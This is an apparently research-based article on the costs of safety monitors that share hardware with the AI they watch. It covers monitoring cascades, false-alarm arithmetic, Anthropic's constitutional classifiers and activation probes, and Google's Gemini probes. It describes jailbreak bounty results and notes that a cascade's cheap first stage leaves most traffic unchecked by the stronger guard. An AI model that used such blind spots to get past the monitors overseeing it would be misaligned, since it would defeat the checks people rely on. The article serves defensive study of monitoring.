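# The cost of safety monitors that share limited hardware with the AI they watch

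## What a safety monitor costs and why the problem is circular

A safety monitor is a component that examines an AI system's inputs, internal activity, outputs or actions and can raise an alert or block them. It is a program, and often an AI model itself, so it needs processors, memory, electricity and time. In many systems it shares these with the monitored model, the AI it watches. If operators find that a monitor uses too many resources, they leave it out, switch it off or run it on only part of the system's activity, however accurate it is.

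An image-recognition system on a single circuit board is small enough for one person to measure most of these costs. Darvishi (2026), in *From Sensors to Silicon*, built one on an AMD development board that stands in for an edge device, meaning a phone, robot, sensor or vehicle that runs AI locally with limited power and memory. The monitor tracks the health of the camera, the classifier's confidence, event counts from the processor, memory traffic, power and temperature, and the state of the network. It uses these readings to determine whether trouble comes from a failing sensor, unfamiliar input, malicious activity, a hardware fault, overload, or several of these at once. It can then switch sensors, swap in another model or reset the hardware. It checks for faults and intrusions, not for dangerous answers from an AI, but a monitor that checked answers would have the same kinds of costs.

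### What a monitor consumes

Darvishi measured the board with the monitor off and with it on, while nothing was going wrong:

| Quantity | Monitor off | Monitor on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per result | 12.8 ms | 13.2 ms | +3.1% |
| Energy per result | 64.0 mJ | 66.6 mJ | +4.1% |
| On-chip memory blocks | 82 | 96 | +17.1% |
| Load on the main processor | 41.6% | 46.1% | +4.5 points |
| Load on the supervising processor | 3.2% | 21.7% | +18.5 points |

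Overhead is the extra compute, memory, energy or time that a monitor adds, as a share of what the monitored model uses alone:

overhead = (cost with the monitor − cost without it) / cost without it

The overhead in time per result, or latency, is (13.2 − 12.8) / 12.8, or 3.1%. The overhead in energy is (66.6 − 64.0) / 64.0, or 4.1%. For memory, the 14 extra blocks are an overhead of 17.1% over what the application used before, but only 4.5% of the 312 blocks on the chip. An engineer can use the share of the chip to judge whether the monitor will fit.

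Low latency overhead doesn't mean a prompt alarm. One diagnosis on this board takes 41.5 ms, and the classifier needs only 13.2 ms per picture, so with pictures arriving back to back about three more answers go out before the diagnosis is ready. The overhead stays at 3.1% because the classifier never waits. If every answer had to wait for its own diagnosis, the delay would grow by 41.5 / 12.8, which is an overhead of 324% from the same monitor. Any monitor that blocks has to face that second kind of number. (The paper is a single-author preprint that labels some of its accuracy results provisional, so all of this is one engineer's account of one board.)

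Monitoring records also take up storage. The board's monitor produces 286 kilobytes of measurements per second, or about 25 gigabytes a day for one device if the operator keeps everything. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe the same problem at a bank that takes on new clients using AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. The agents verify identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks. They argue that a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractical to keep and process, and that even a bank willing to pay for one would find the data scattered among companies that don't share it.

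Someone also has to review the alarms. A reviewer at the bank needs to know banking, as well as how to sort alerts, to decide whether an agent made a defensible judgment or a discriminatory one. Published overhead figures usually cover only compute, leaving out log storage and human review. If a monitor raises many alarms, the reviewers can easily cost more than the compute.

The benefits of monitoring need separate measures from its costs. Coverage is the share of a system's activity that a monitor examines. Of the cases it examines, recall is the share of harmful ones that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. A monitor with 90% recall that examines a random tenth of the traffic catches 9% of the harmful cases, because coverage and recall multiply. A developer who reports recall without coverage therefore hasn't shown how much of the harm the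 monitor catches.

### The circular argument

"Recursive resource problem" is a descriptive label for the difficulty, not an established term. The argument runs:

1. An AI system capable enough to do serious damage needs a monitor.
2. A monitor able to understand that system needs resources of its own.
3. Those resources come from the same limited supply that the system runs on.
4. The monitor can fail too, so something has to check it, and the checker also needs resources.

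Incidents provide some evidence that AI agents need a monitor. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Agents also have more power to act than before. Srikumar and Nguyen report that "action" tools, which edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

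Engineers can reduce the monitoring an agent needs by confining it to a sealed environment (a sandbox) or withholding dangerous tools. For example, nobody needs to watch the payments of an agent that cannot send money. But Srikumar and Nguyen argue that relying on restrictions alone, without a monitor, assumes someone can predict the failures, and this seems right.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that a monitor needs a lot of compute to understand the AI it watches. The best evidence for it comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, which found that weak models monitoring a stronger agent did better when they could use more compute on each case before answering. Extra compute helped more when the monitors could also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. AISI describes using one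 frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical, and such a monitor could plausibly need a large fraction of the compute used by the agent it watches.

Oversight can require more compute for the monitored model, even if the monitor stays the same size. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that developers could replace a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, keeping the same capability and increasing monitorability but using more total compute.

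Many useful monitors don't need to match the intelligence of the AI they watch, and the computation they need depends on what they have to check. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. It adds little computation because the monitored model has already produced the activations. A guard model, a separate language model trained to classify inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe, needs more computation because it must process the text itself. In a robot, a monitor may only need to predict whether the next movement leaves a safe region. If it does, a simple, well-tested fallback controller replaces the AI's action with its own.

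Longer running times don't always produce more accurate diagnoses, either. Darvishi varied how much recent history the board's monitor considers. Going from 8 time steps to 24 raised the share of exactly correct diagnoses from 88.4% to 91.8% and the running time from 31.2 to 41.5 ms. At 48 steps, the running time rose to 60.3 ms, but the share of correct diagnoses fell slightly, to 91.4%.

On an edge device, the monitor and the AI share a fixed battery, memory and heat budget, and Darvishi notes that these limits "also constrain the assurance mechanism itself". In a data centre, the operator can buy more chips, so the shared limit is money. Srikumar and Nguyen say that companies now decide what to monitor based more on engineering budgets than on risk.

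*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views gathered for NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's AI centre held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants said that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and they saw a need for "making monitoring cheap enough to be practical". These remarks from unnamed attendees show that practitioners consider the problem real, but not how many organisations went without a monitor.

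Monitors fail, and AISI's primer describes many of the techniques as new, with efficacy and limits that are poorly understood. Monitors therefore need checking, which raises two questions. The resource regress is the question of whether there are enough resources to run a checker, a checker for that checker, and so on. The assurance regress is the question of why anyone should trust the last checker in the chain. The first question has a reassuring answer, but it does not help answer the second.

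### Why the cost can converge and the trust does not

Let the monitored model cost 1 unit to run, and let every checker cost a fixed fraction r of whatever it checks. The monitor costs r, the monitor's checker costs r × r, the next one r × r × r. The total is

S = r + r² + r³ + …

Multiplying every term by r gives the same series without its first term, so S − rS = r, and therefore

S = r / (1 − r)

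If each monitor costs a fraction r of what it watches, the total cost of an endless series of monitors is finite whenever r is below 1. When r is 20%, the whole series costs 25% as much as the monitored model, only five percentage points more than the first monitor alone. When r is 1%, the total is about 1.01%. In both cases the first monitor accounts for most of the cost, so an operator who can afford it can nearly always afford the rest.

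The formula also shows that this approach stops working as r rises. At r = 50%, the tower needs as many resources as the monitored model itself. At r = 100%, every checker needs as many resources as its subject, so the total grows without limit as layers are added. Frontier agents that watch frontier agents could approach r = 100% if the reviewer thinks as long as the agent does, though a reviewer that reads a finished transcript once should need far fewer resources. Even a trivial checker occupies some memory, so the later terms don't shrink forever, but this hardly matters with three or four layers.

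Trust doesn't add up in this way. At r = 20%, the tenth checker runs on about one ten-millionth of the monitored model's compute. Nothing that small can follow the reasoning of the layers below it. It might confirm that they are still running, which is useful, but not that their judgments are right. The upper layers need so little compute because each does less checking than the one below it.

Shared flaws do even more damage. If each layer misses one failure in ten and the misses are independent, three layers together miss one failure in a thousand. But if a common fault, such as a corrupted clock or a blind spot from shared training data, disables all the layers in one case out of fifty, the miss rate never falls below 2%, however many layers there are.

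The experiments on Darvishi's board inject faults into the image recognition and the programmable circuits, but assume that the supervising processor, the timestamp source and the recovery controls work correctly. That assumption ends the regress in which each monitor needs another to check it. The paper acknowledges this and leaves duplicate supervisors and independent safety monitoring for future work. Every real design trusts some component that nothing else checks. Engineers can make that trust defensible by keeping the component simple enough to test thoroughly, or by using attestation, in which hardware provides signed evidence that a particular program ran unaltered. Attestation can show that the monitor ran, but not whether it judged correctly.

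The assurance regress also applies to institutions. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how anyone can trust a company's internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common. Rao and colleagues list this question among the obstacles but don't answer it, and more compute wouldn't settle it.

### Paying for the expensive monitor only when it is needed

The usual way to bring r down is a cascade, a chain of monitors in which a cheap one sees everything and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. If the cheap monitor has overhead C1, the costly one would have overhead C2 on the full traffic, and the cheap one passes on a fraction f, then

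cost = C1 + f × C2

In an invented example, an operator has a monitor with 90% recall and 25% overhead, which she finds too high. She puts a filter in front of it that adds 0.1% overhead and passes on 5% of all traffic, including 95% of the harmful cases. If the cases passed on are of average length, total overhead falls to 0.1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 1.35%. Recall falls too, because both stages must now flag a harmful case for it to be caught. If the two stages err independently, together they catch 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of harmful cases.

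She could also have reached 1.35% by running the good monitor on a random 5.4% sample. Since that monitor catches 90% of the harm it checks, its overall recall would be 4.9%. The cascade catches about seventeen times as much harm on the same budget. This is the main reason developers build cascades, and Srikumar and Nguyen credit one with cutting the compute overhead of Anthropic's classifiers from over 20% to about 1%. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI monitors its own models first with probes, then with reviewer models and investigative agents, and finally with human responders.

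Overall recall depends only slightly on the independence assumption here. It stays at 90% if the good monitor would have missed every harmful case that the filter loses, and drops to 85% if the two stages miss entirely different cases. The filter's recall matters more, because the second stage never receives what the filter drops. A filter that keeps only 60% of harmful cases limits the whole cascade to 60%, however good the second monitor is. Both recall figures come from tests, and people who are trying to get past a filter may well produce cases that the tests lacked.

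The overhead depends mostly on f, the share of traffic that the filter passes on for examination. If unusual traffic doubles that share, the overhead rises from 1.35% to 2.6%. If the filter passed everything on, the overhead would be 25.1%, which is higher than with no filter. An operator who buys only enough hardware for an average day must either slow the service or let cases through unexamined when the filter passes on more than usual, and this may happen during an attack.

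Memory is a further constraint, especially on an edge device. The formula averages compute and energy over many cases, but a phone has to either keep the large monitor in memory for the one case in twenty that needs it or load it from storage each time, which adds delay. A cascade can therefore use little energy and still need more memory than the phone has.

### Rare harm and the price of false alarms

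Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and ten of them are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag nine of the ten harmful requests. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 harmless requests, which is about 1,100 false alarms for each true one.

If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes about 830 hours. That would occupy 104 people on eight-hour shifts, who would find nine real cases between them. To get down to one false alarm per true alarm, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.0009%. False alarms outnumber true ones because the harm is so rare, and improving recall would not fix that.

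Human review is in effect a very expensive last stage of the cascade, so it belongs in the formula:

cost = C1 + f1 × C2 + f1 × f2 × C3

Here f1 is the share of traffic that the filter passes to the second monitor, f2 is the share of that traffic that the second monitor flags, and C3 is the cost of having people read everything. C3 is so large that f1 × f2 × C3 can outweigh the other terms even when f1 × f2 is tiny.

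The hypothetical filter may reduce false alarms, but it is hard to know in advance by how much. It passes 50,000 of the million requests to the good monitor. If that monitor keeps its 1% false positive rate on them, it raises about 500 false alarms, which five or six reviewers can handle. But the filter selects requests that look suspicious, and those are the most likely to cause false alarms in the good monitor too. In the worst case, the 50,000 include all 10,000 requests that would cause false alarms without the filter, and the operator still needs 104 reviewers. The operator can only find the actual rate by testing the good monitor on filtered traffic.

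She could skip the reviewers and block every flagged request automatically. The original monitor would then block 10,000 harmless requests a day, and customers would press her to loosen it or switch it off. Or she could hire too few reviewers and let them hurry. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They give a burnout rate of 71% among security operations centre staff.

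They take two remedies from that field. One is sampling, as in network monitoring, where a tool may log one packet in every thousand. Sampling works well for measuring traffic but poorly for catching rare harm. If there were ten harmful requests a day, a log of one request in a thousand would record one of them about once every hundred days.

The other remedy is to match monitoring to risk, so that an agent that summarises meeting notes gets a light check and one that runs compliance checks on loans gets a heavy one. This works better because reviewers work where harm is less rare, so they catch more of it for each false alarm. But someone has to predict where harm will occur, and Srikumar and Nguyen object to sandboxes for relying on the same kind of prediction.

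## Anthropic's classifiers against dangerous requests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published how much computing power several versions of one monitor need, and the later versions need less. The monitor blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse requests for such help, but people sometimes get past that training with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The monitor mainly targets universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. A novice would need many correct answers in a row to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on only one question in ten wouldn't help them much.

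### The first version cost almost a quarter as much as the model

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used two guard models to monitor Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One read the user's input, and the other read Claude's answer as it appeared. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second guard estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate crossed a threshold. The researchers trained both guards on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

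Based on prices, the two guards added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of inference (running the model to produce answers). Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from the Claude.ai website, counted the tokens each model would read or write, and multiplied by what Anthropic charges customers for models of each size. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so the input guard accounted for about 97% of the tokens the guards read. Prices include a profit margin, and the calculation assumes an efficient implementation, so the true compute overhead could be somewhat higher or lower.

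In a bounty programme, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype used classifiers as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, so it needed much more compute than the later version. It also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. The researchers then switched to classifiers based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. This later version blocked over 95% of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone.

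It also refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than an unguarded Claude did, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the paper, notes that the increase was not statistically significant. The post also reports on a week-long public test of the technique, in which 339 experienced participants spent about 3,700 hours and one found a universal jailbreak.

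Shrinking the classifiers probably made them somewhat less robust. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones consistently caught more. Speed also matters, because cutting off an answer helps only if it happens early enough. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, Claude gave harmful information in 117 before the output classifier reacted.

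### Re-using the monitored model's computation

A separate guard model reads the whole conversation from scratch, even though Claude has just read it. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a monitor could reuse Claude's computation instead. It looked only at users' prompts, because they contain most of the tokens.

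A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a new list of activations for that token. A linear probe turns them into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The expression w · a multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the total, z, into a probability, so −4 becomes 2%, 0 becomes 50%, and 4 becomes 98%. Training only finds w and b. Because the probe relies on a weighted sum, it works only if the monitored model's layers have already separated dangerous text from harmless text.

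A probe gives one score per token, and a prompt can contain thousands of tokens. Averaging over all of them works badly on long prompts, because a short dangerous passage disappears among harmless ones. In the tests, the probe that averaged everything did worse than the smallest guard model. An exponential moving average solves this:

m_t = α × s_t + (1 − α) × m_(t−1)

The running value m_t is a weighted average of the current token's score s_t and the previous running value. Cunningham and colleagues set the weight α to 0.5, so the current token counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. The prompt's final score is the highest value m_t reaches, so a short dangerous passage can trigger the probe wherever it occurs.

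The researchers also tried adding a question at the end of the prompt about whether the text is harmful, then probing only the last token. A more powerful method was to copy the model's final layer and retrain the copy to classify text as harmful or not. The copy takes its input from the layers below, and the original model stays as it was, so its answers to users don't change.

| Monitor | Cost as a share of the monitored model | Detection of harmful prompts |
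|---|---|---|
| Probe with moving average | 0.1%* | Between guard models that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe with an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | Similar to a guard model that costs 25% |

The compute figures with asterisks are illustrative. The real ones depend on Claude's architecture, which Anthropic keeps secret, so outsiders can't conclude that a retrained layer uses exactly one-sixth as much compute as the guard it matches. It must use much less, though, because a large model has many layers and this method adds only one.

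Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining only the last one. This is evidence that a monitor doesn't need much compute of its own. The monitored model had already done most of the necessary computation, at least for recognising requests about biological weapons.

Cunningham and colleagues then used each low-compute monitor as the first stage of a cascade, followed by the largest classifier, which was as big as the monitored model. The retrained layer and the moving-average probe both cut the computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. The probe was the best first stage when the overhead had to stay below 5%. But nobody had tried to defeat these monitors. Some of the harmful prompts came from people attacking Claude, but they were trying to get past other safeguards.

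### Four systems compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a system for real traffic. The 2025 design's output guard checked Claude's answers without seeing the user's questions, so it could miss answers that look dangerous only alongside the question. The researchers first replaced the two guards with one "exchange classifier" that reads both sides of the conversation. It needed 50% more compute because a model of Haiku's size now had to read the answers too, which a smaller model had done before.

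Anthropic then built a two-stage cascade to reduce the computation needed. A small guard model screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large. In the final version, which the paper calls production-grade, a linear probe replaces the small guard.

| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
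|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate guards | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The compute column measures the monitors relative to the two separate guards, so 3.5 means 3.5% of the guards' compute, not a 3.5% overhead on the model. If the guards added 23.7% to the model's compute, as in 2025, the overhead would be about 0.8%. This roughly agrees with Anthropic's blog post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports an overhead of about 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4.

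Anthropic's progress on false alarms looks smaller in the table's refusal column than in the blog post. The post reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. In the table, the rebuilt version of the older design has a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the drop to 0.050% is about a third. The cascade and the exchange classifier both refuse less than the production system. The table's rates come from different periods and different Claude models, so small gaps between them may mean nothing, but 0.073% is still a better baseline than the 2025 figure, which was a statistically insignificant result from 5,000 conversations.

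### Where the savings came from

In the two-stage cascade, the small guard uses about 77% of the total compute because it processes all the traffic, while the large guard processes only 10%. If running the large guard on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the small guard takes a third of that, or 0.333. The large guard adds 0.1, for a total of 0.433. Even if the large guard used no compute, the total would fall by only about 23%.

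The cascade needs 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but part of this saving comes from Anthropic's switch to newer models and improvements to the software that runs them. According to the paper, the updated large guard alone would have cut compute by a factor of 3. The two-stage design accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8 (5.4 / 3).

These numbers are slightly inconsistent. A cascade that uses 0.433 times the compute of its large guard reduces compute by a factor of 2.3, which would leave a factor of only 2.3 for the newer models and software. The production system provides a check. Its probe uses almost no compute, so nearly all of its 3.5 units go to the large guard, which reads 5.5% of the traffic. Running that guard on all the traffic would then take 3.5 / 0.055, or about 64 units. Going from 150 units to 64 is also a factor of 2.3, so the factor for newer models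 and software is probably closer to 2.3 than to 3, although the paper's figures are rounded and the traffic was not identical. With either factor, newer models and better software account for at least half of the 5.4-fold reduction, and they would have reduced the compute for a single classifier as well.

The drop from 27.8 units to 3.5 is due much more to the design. The small guard accounted for about 21.4 of the 27.8 units, and replacing it with a probe removed nearly all of them. The share of traffic that reaches the large guard also fell from 10% to 5.5%, which removed about 3 more units.

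### Why the probe is almost free

The paper uses Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, to illustrate how little computation a probe needs. A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation. If it reads every layer, it needs 2 × layers × width operations per token, where the width is the number of activations per layer. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 46 layers and a width of 4,096, so the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A guard model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. By this count, the guard model needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe.

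The paper's dimensions for this model are wrong, however. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, a post on Google's developer blog, lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the model's predecessor 46 layers, the paper's figure, but a width of 4,608, so the paper's width of 4,096 matches neither model. With the right numbers, a probe needs about 667,000 operations per token, 77% more than the paper's figure. The paper's estimate for the guard is sound, since Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the 4-billion model about 3.9 billion parameters for text, which makes 7.8 billion operations. The probe therefore needs about 12,000 times fewer operations than the guard, rather than 21,000 times fewer, which still clearly supports the paper's conclusion. It adds about 0.001% to the arithmetic of the 27-billion model that it would monitor.

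Besides computing power for its own arithmetic, a probe needs access to the monitored model's activations. When Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes, moving saved activations out of the chips' fast memory and back took longer than computing them again. A probe adds almost no overhead only if it runs where the monitored model runs. Each probe is also trained on the activations of one particular model, so a new Claude model needs a new probe. A company that rents a model over the internet without access to its activations can't use a probe.

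### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

The production system's probe runs while Claude is still producing its answer, so it has to classify incomplete text. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways to handle this.

The researchers averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens. Suppose that harmless text scores −4 per token and one odd token scores +10. Alone, that token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. Averaged with 15 ordinary neighbours, it gives a score of −3.1, or a probability of 4%. A passage that is dangerous throughout keeps its high score. In deployment, the researchers use an exponential moving average instead, because it stores one number instead of 16.

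The other change was a softmax-weighted loss, in which a token's error counts in proportion to the exponential of its score. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but many harmful conversations open harmlessly. If every token counted equally, training would penalise the probe for giving those openings a low score, and would push it towards 50% on any opening that harmful and harmless conversations share. With the researchers' settings, a token that scores +4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe therefore does well on a harmful conversation if it raises a confident alarm somewhere, and its low scores on the opening hardly matter, but one confident false alarm in a harmless conversation brings a heavy penalty. This suits a monitor that can stop an answer with a single alarm.

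The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the probe did better than the small guard and almost as well as the one from Claude Haiku 4.5. Both training changes helped. The best version of the probe combined them and read every layer, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against it. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Sharma and colleagues had also found that extra refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The refusal rate for chemists and biologists can therefore be much higher than the average, even when the average is low.

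When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the large guard and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score

The guard can therefore override a mistaken probe if the guard's confidence is high enough. On the test exchanges, this combination outperformed the large guard on every measure and used about a hundredth of the compute.

### A month of live traffic

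From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a "shadow deployment" on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning that it scored real conversations without affecting what users received. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the large guard, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If the probe had blocked everything it escalated, Claude would have refused about one exchange in 18.

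With 5.5% of exchanges going to the large guard, the system uses about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run that guard on everything, compared with a hundredth on the test data. The invented cascade in the previous section passed on a similar share of its traffic, 5%.

The trial provides little evidence about recall, because nobody knows how many dangerous exchanges passed through the system that month or how many of the flagged exchanges were dangerous. The blog post describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused, so it is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate.

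The overhead of about 1% applies to Claude Opus 4, but the trial monitored Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model. Monitoring a smaller model doesn't reduce the compute the monitor needs. If the large guard would use 25% as much compute as Sonnet when run on all traffic, as a Haiku guard did in 2025, then running it on 5.5% of traffic adds about 1.4%. The same protection would add an even larger percentage to the compute a small model needs.

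The compute overhead doesn't include every cost of the monitors. Anthropic paid $95,000 to participants in its first bounty programme and $55,000 after the public test, and later offered up to $35,000 for a single jailbreak. It also has to generate training data and retrain the monitors. A small developer has far fewer conversations to spread these costs over than Anthropic does, and may find them harder to afford than the extra compute.

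The probe checks every exchange, but the constitution behind these systems covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not fraud, cyberattacks or an AI agent's own misbehaviour. Detecting each of these other harms would require new training data and tests, though probes for several kinds of harm could share the same activations with little extra computation.

### Is the cheapest system also the most robust?

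The production system has the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust of the four as well as the cheapest. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The rates depend on very few such attacks:

| System | Monitored model | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities |
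|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate guards | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 |

One more discovery would have doubled the production system's rate to 0.010 per thousand attempts and put it behind both the exchange classifier and the cascade, so the comparison is weak. The cascade and the production system had 6 vulnerabilities between them, and the production system received 26% of their combined attempts. If the two were equally robust, each vulnerability would have a 26% chance of turning up in the production system, and the production system would have one vulnerability or none about half the time. The same calculation against the two separate guards gives 15%, which is suggestive but well above the usual 5% threshold for statistical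 significance.

Judging the answer together with the question probably made the monitors more robust, though it also took more compute. The three newer systems all work this way, and between them they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate guards. If there were no real difference, a gap this large in their favour would appear about 4.5% of the time. The later reductions in compute seem to have done no visible damage to robustness.

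Even this calculation assumes that the attempts were independent and the contests comparable, and neither is quite true. One skilled participant can make thousands of related attempts. For the cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The extra help should have made attacks easier, which counts in favour of the newer systems, but the new questions may have been harder. The monitored models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little when comparing the separate guards with the exchange classifier, because Sharma and colleagues found that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. They may be right, but a newer Claude could also refuse more attacks on its own.

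Other measures are mixed. Participants took an average of 33 hours to find serious vulnerabilities in the cascade, and the only attack on the exchange classifier that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to find. The one serious vulnerability found in the production system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest discovery in any of the other systems. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A low count of vulnerabilities in a bounty contest therefore shows that attacks are hard for participants to find, but better-equipped attackers may do better.

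Anthropic seems to have cut the monitor's compute to about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's without losing any robustness that these tests could detect. The system that used the least compute also ranked as the most robust. That ranking may be correct, but one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to establish it.

### What the first stage lets through

In their 2025 study of re-use, Cunningham and colleagues warn that in every cascade of this kind, the strong classifier never examines what the weak first stage lets through. They add that a first stage only slightly worse on ordinary data could still give attackers a significant advantage. In the December trial, the large guard did not check 94.5% of the traffic.

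A partial reply in the 2026 paper is that probes and guard models make partly independent errors. When the jailbreak exchanges were ranked by how suspicious they were, the probe's ranking matched the large guard's less closely than the small guard's did. Combining the probe with the large guard also worked better than combining the two guards. The probe apparently detects signs of harm that guard models miss, and vice versa.

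This is a good argument for combining scores, but it doesn't directly address the warning. The system combines scores only for exchanges that the probe has already escalated. If the probe gives a dangerous exchange a low score, the exchange never reaches the guard, even if the guard would have recognised it. Independent errors can even reduce a cascade's recall, as in the invented example with 90% and 95% recall, where the two stages together caught only 85.5%.

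Independence between the probe and the guard helps indirectly, by reducing false alarms. If the two rarely raise the same false alarm, requiring both to agree removes most of them. The operator can then lower the thresholds to catch more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. The 2025 study found signs of this on fixed test data, where some cascades did slightly better than their strongest classifier alone. According to the study, the advantage might not last once people deliberately attack the first stage.

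The production system's design is a better answer to the warning than the independence argument is. The probe's threshold is low enough to escalate about 110 exchanges for every one that the system finally flags, so a dangerous exchange has to look quite ordinary to get past it. The probe also keeps scoring while Claude answers, so an exchange that begins innocently can still reach the large guard. In the tests, the probe almost matched the large guard, so it isn't a very weak first stage.

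Anthropic's researchers have given different views on whether a probe is harder to fool than a guard model. Anthropic's 2026 post argues that attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its activations. The 2025 study suggested that probes might instead hold up worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model being attacked. The best evidence so far comes from the 1,736 hours people spent attacking the production system, which exposed one serious vulnerability. This favours the 2026 view, but the attacks tested the probe and the guard together, so they can't show how often the probe itself failed.

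An operator could look for such failures by sending the large guard a random sample of the exchanges that the probe passed. A 1% sample would add little computation, raising the guard's workload from 5.5% of traffic to about 6.4%, but a sample that small would rarely include a dangerous exchange.

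## Google's activation probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind also monitors its models with probes, and has published detailed results on where the probes fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes mostly on short, single requests, then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens, longer conversations and jailbreaks. Researchers call this mismatch between training data and later traffic a distribution shift.

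The probes read only the user's input, so they can raise an alarm before Gemini answers but can't catch a dangerous answer to a harmless-looking request. Cyber requests are hard to classify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Someone who asks how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach may be a student, and someone who wants Gemini to find weaknesses in a program may have written it. The tests therefore include harmless security questions that experts labelled, as well as ordinary coding requests.

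Google's probe reads a single layer halfway through Gemini, whereas Anthropic's production probe reads every layer of Claude. Activations from one layer are small enough to store on disk, so Kramár and colleagues could compute them once and then train many probes on small machines without running Gemini again. They didn't test a probe that reads every layer, so the loss in accuracy, if any, is unknown.

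### Why averaging hides a short passage

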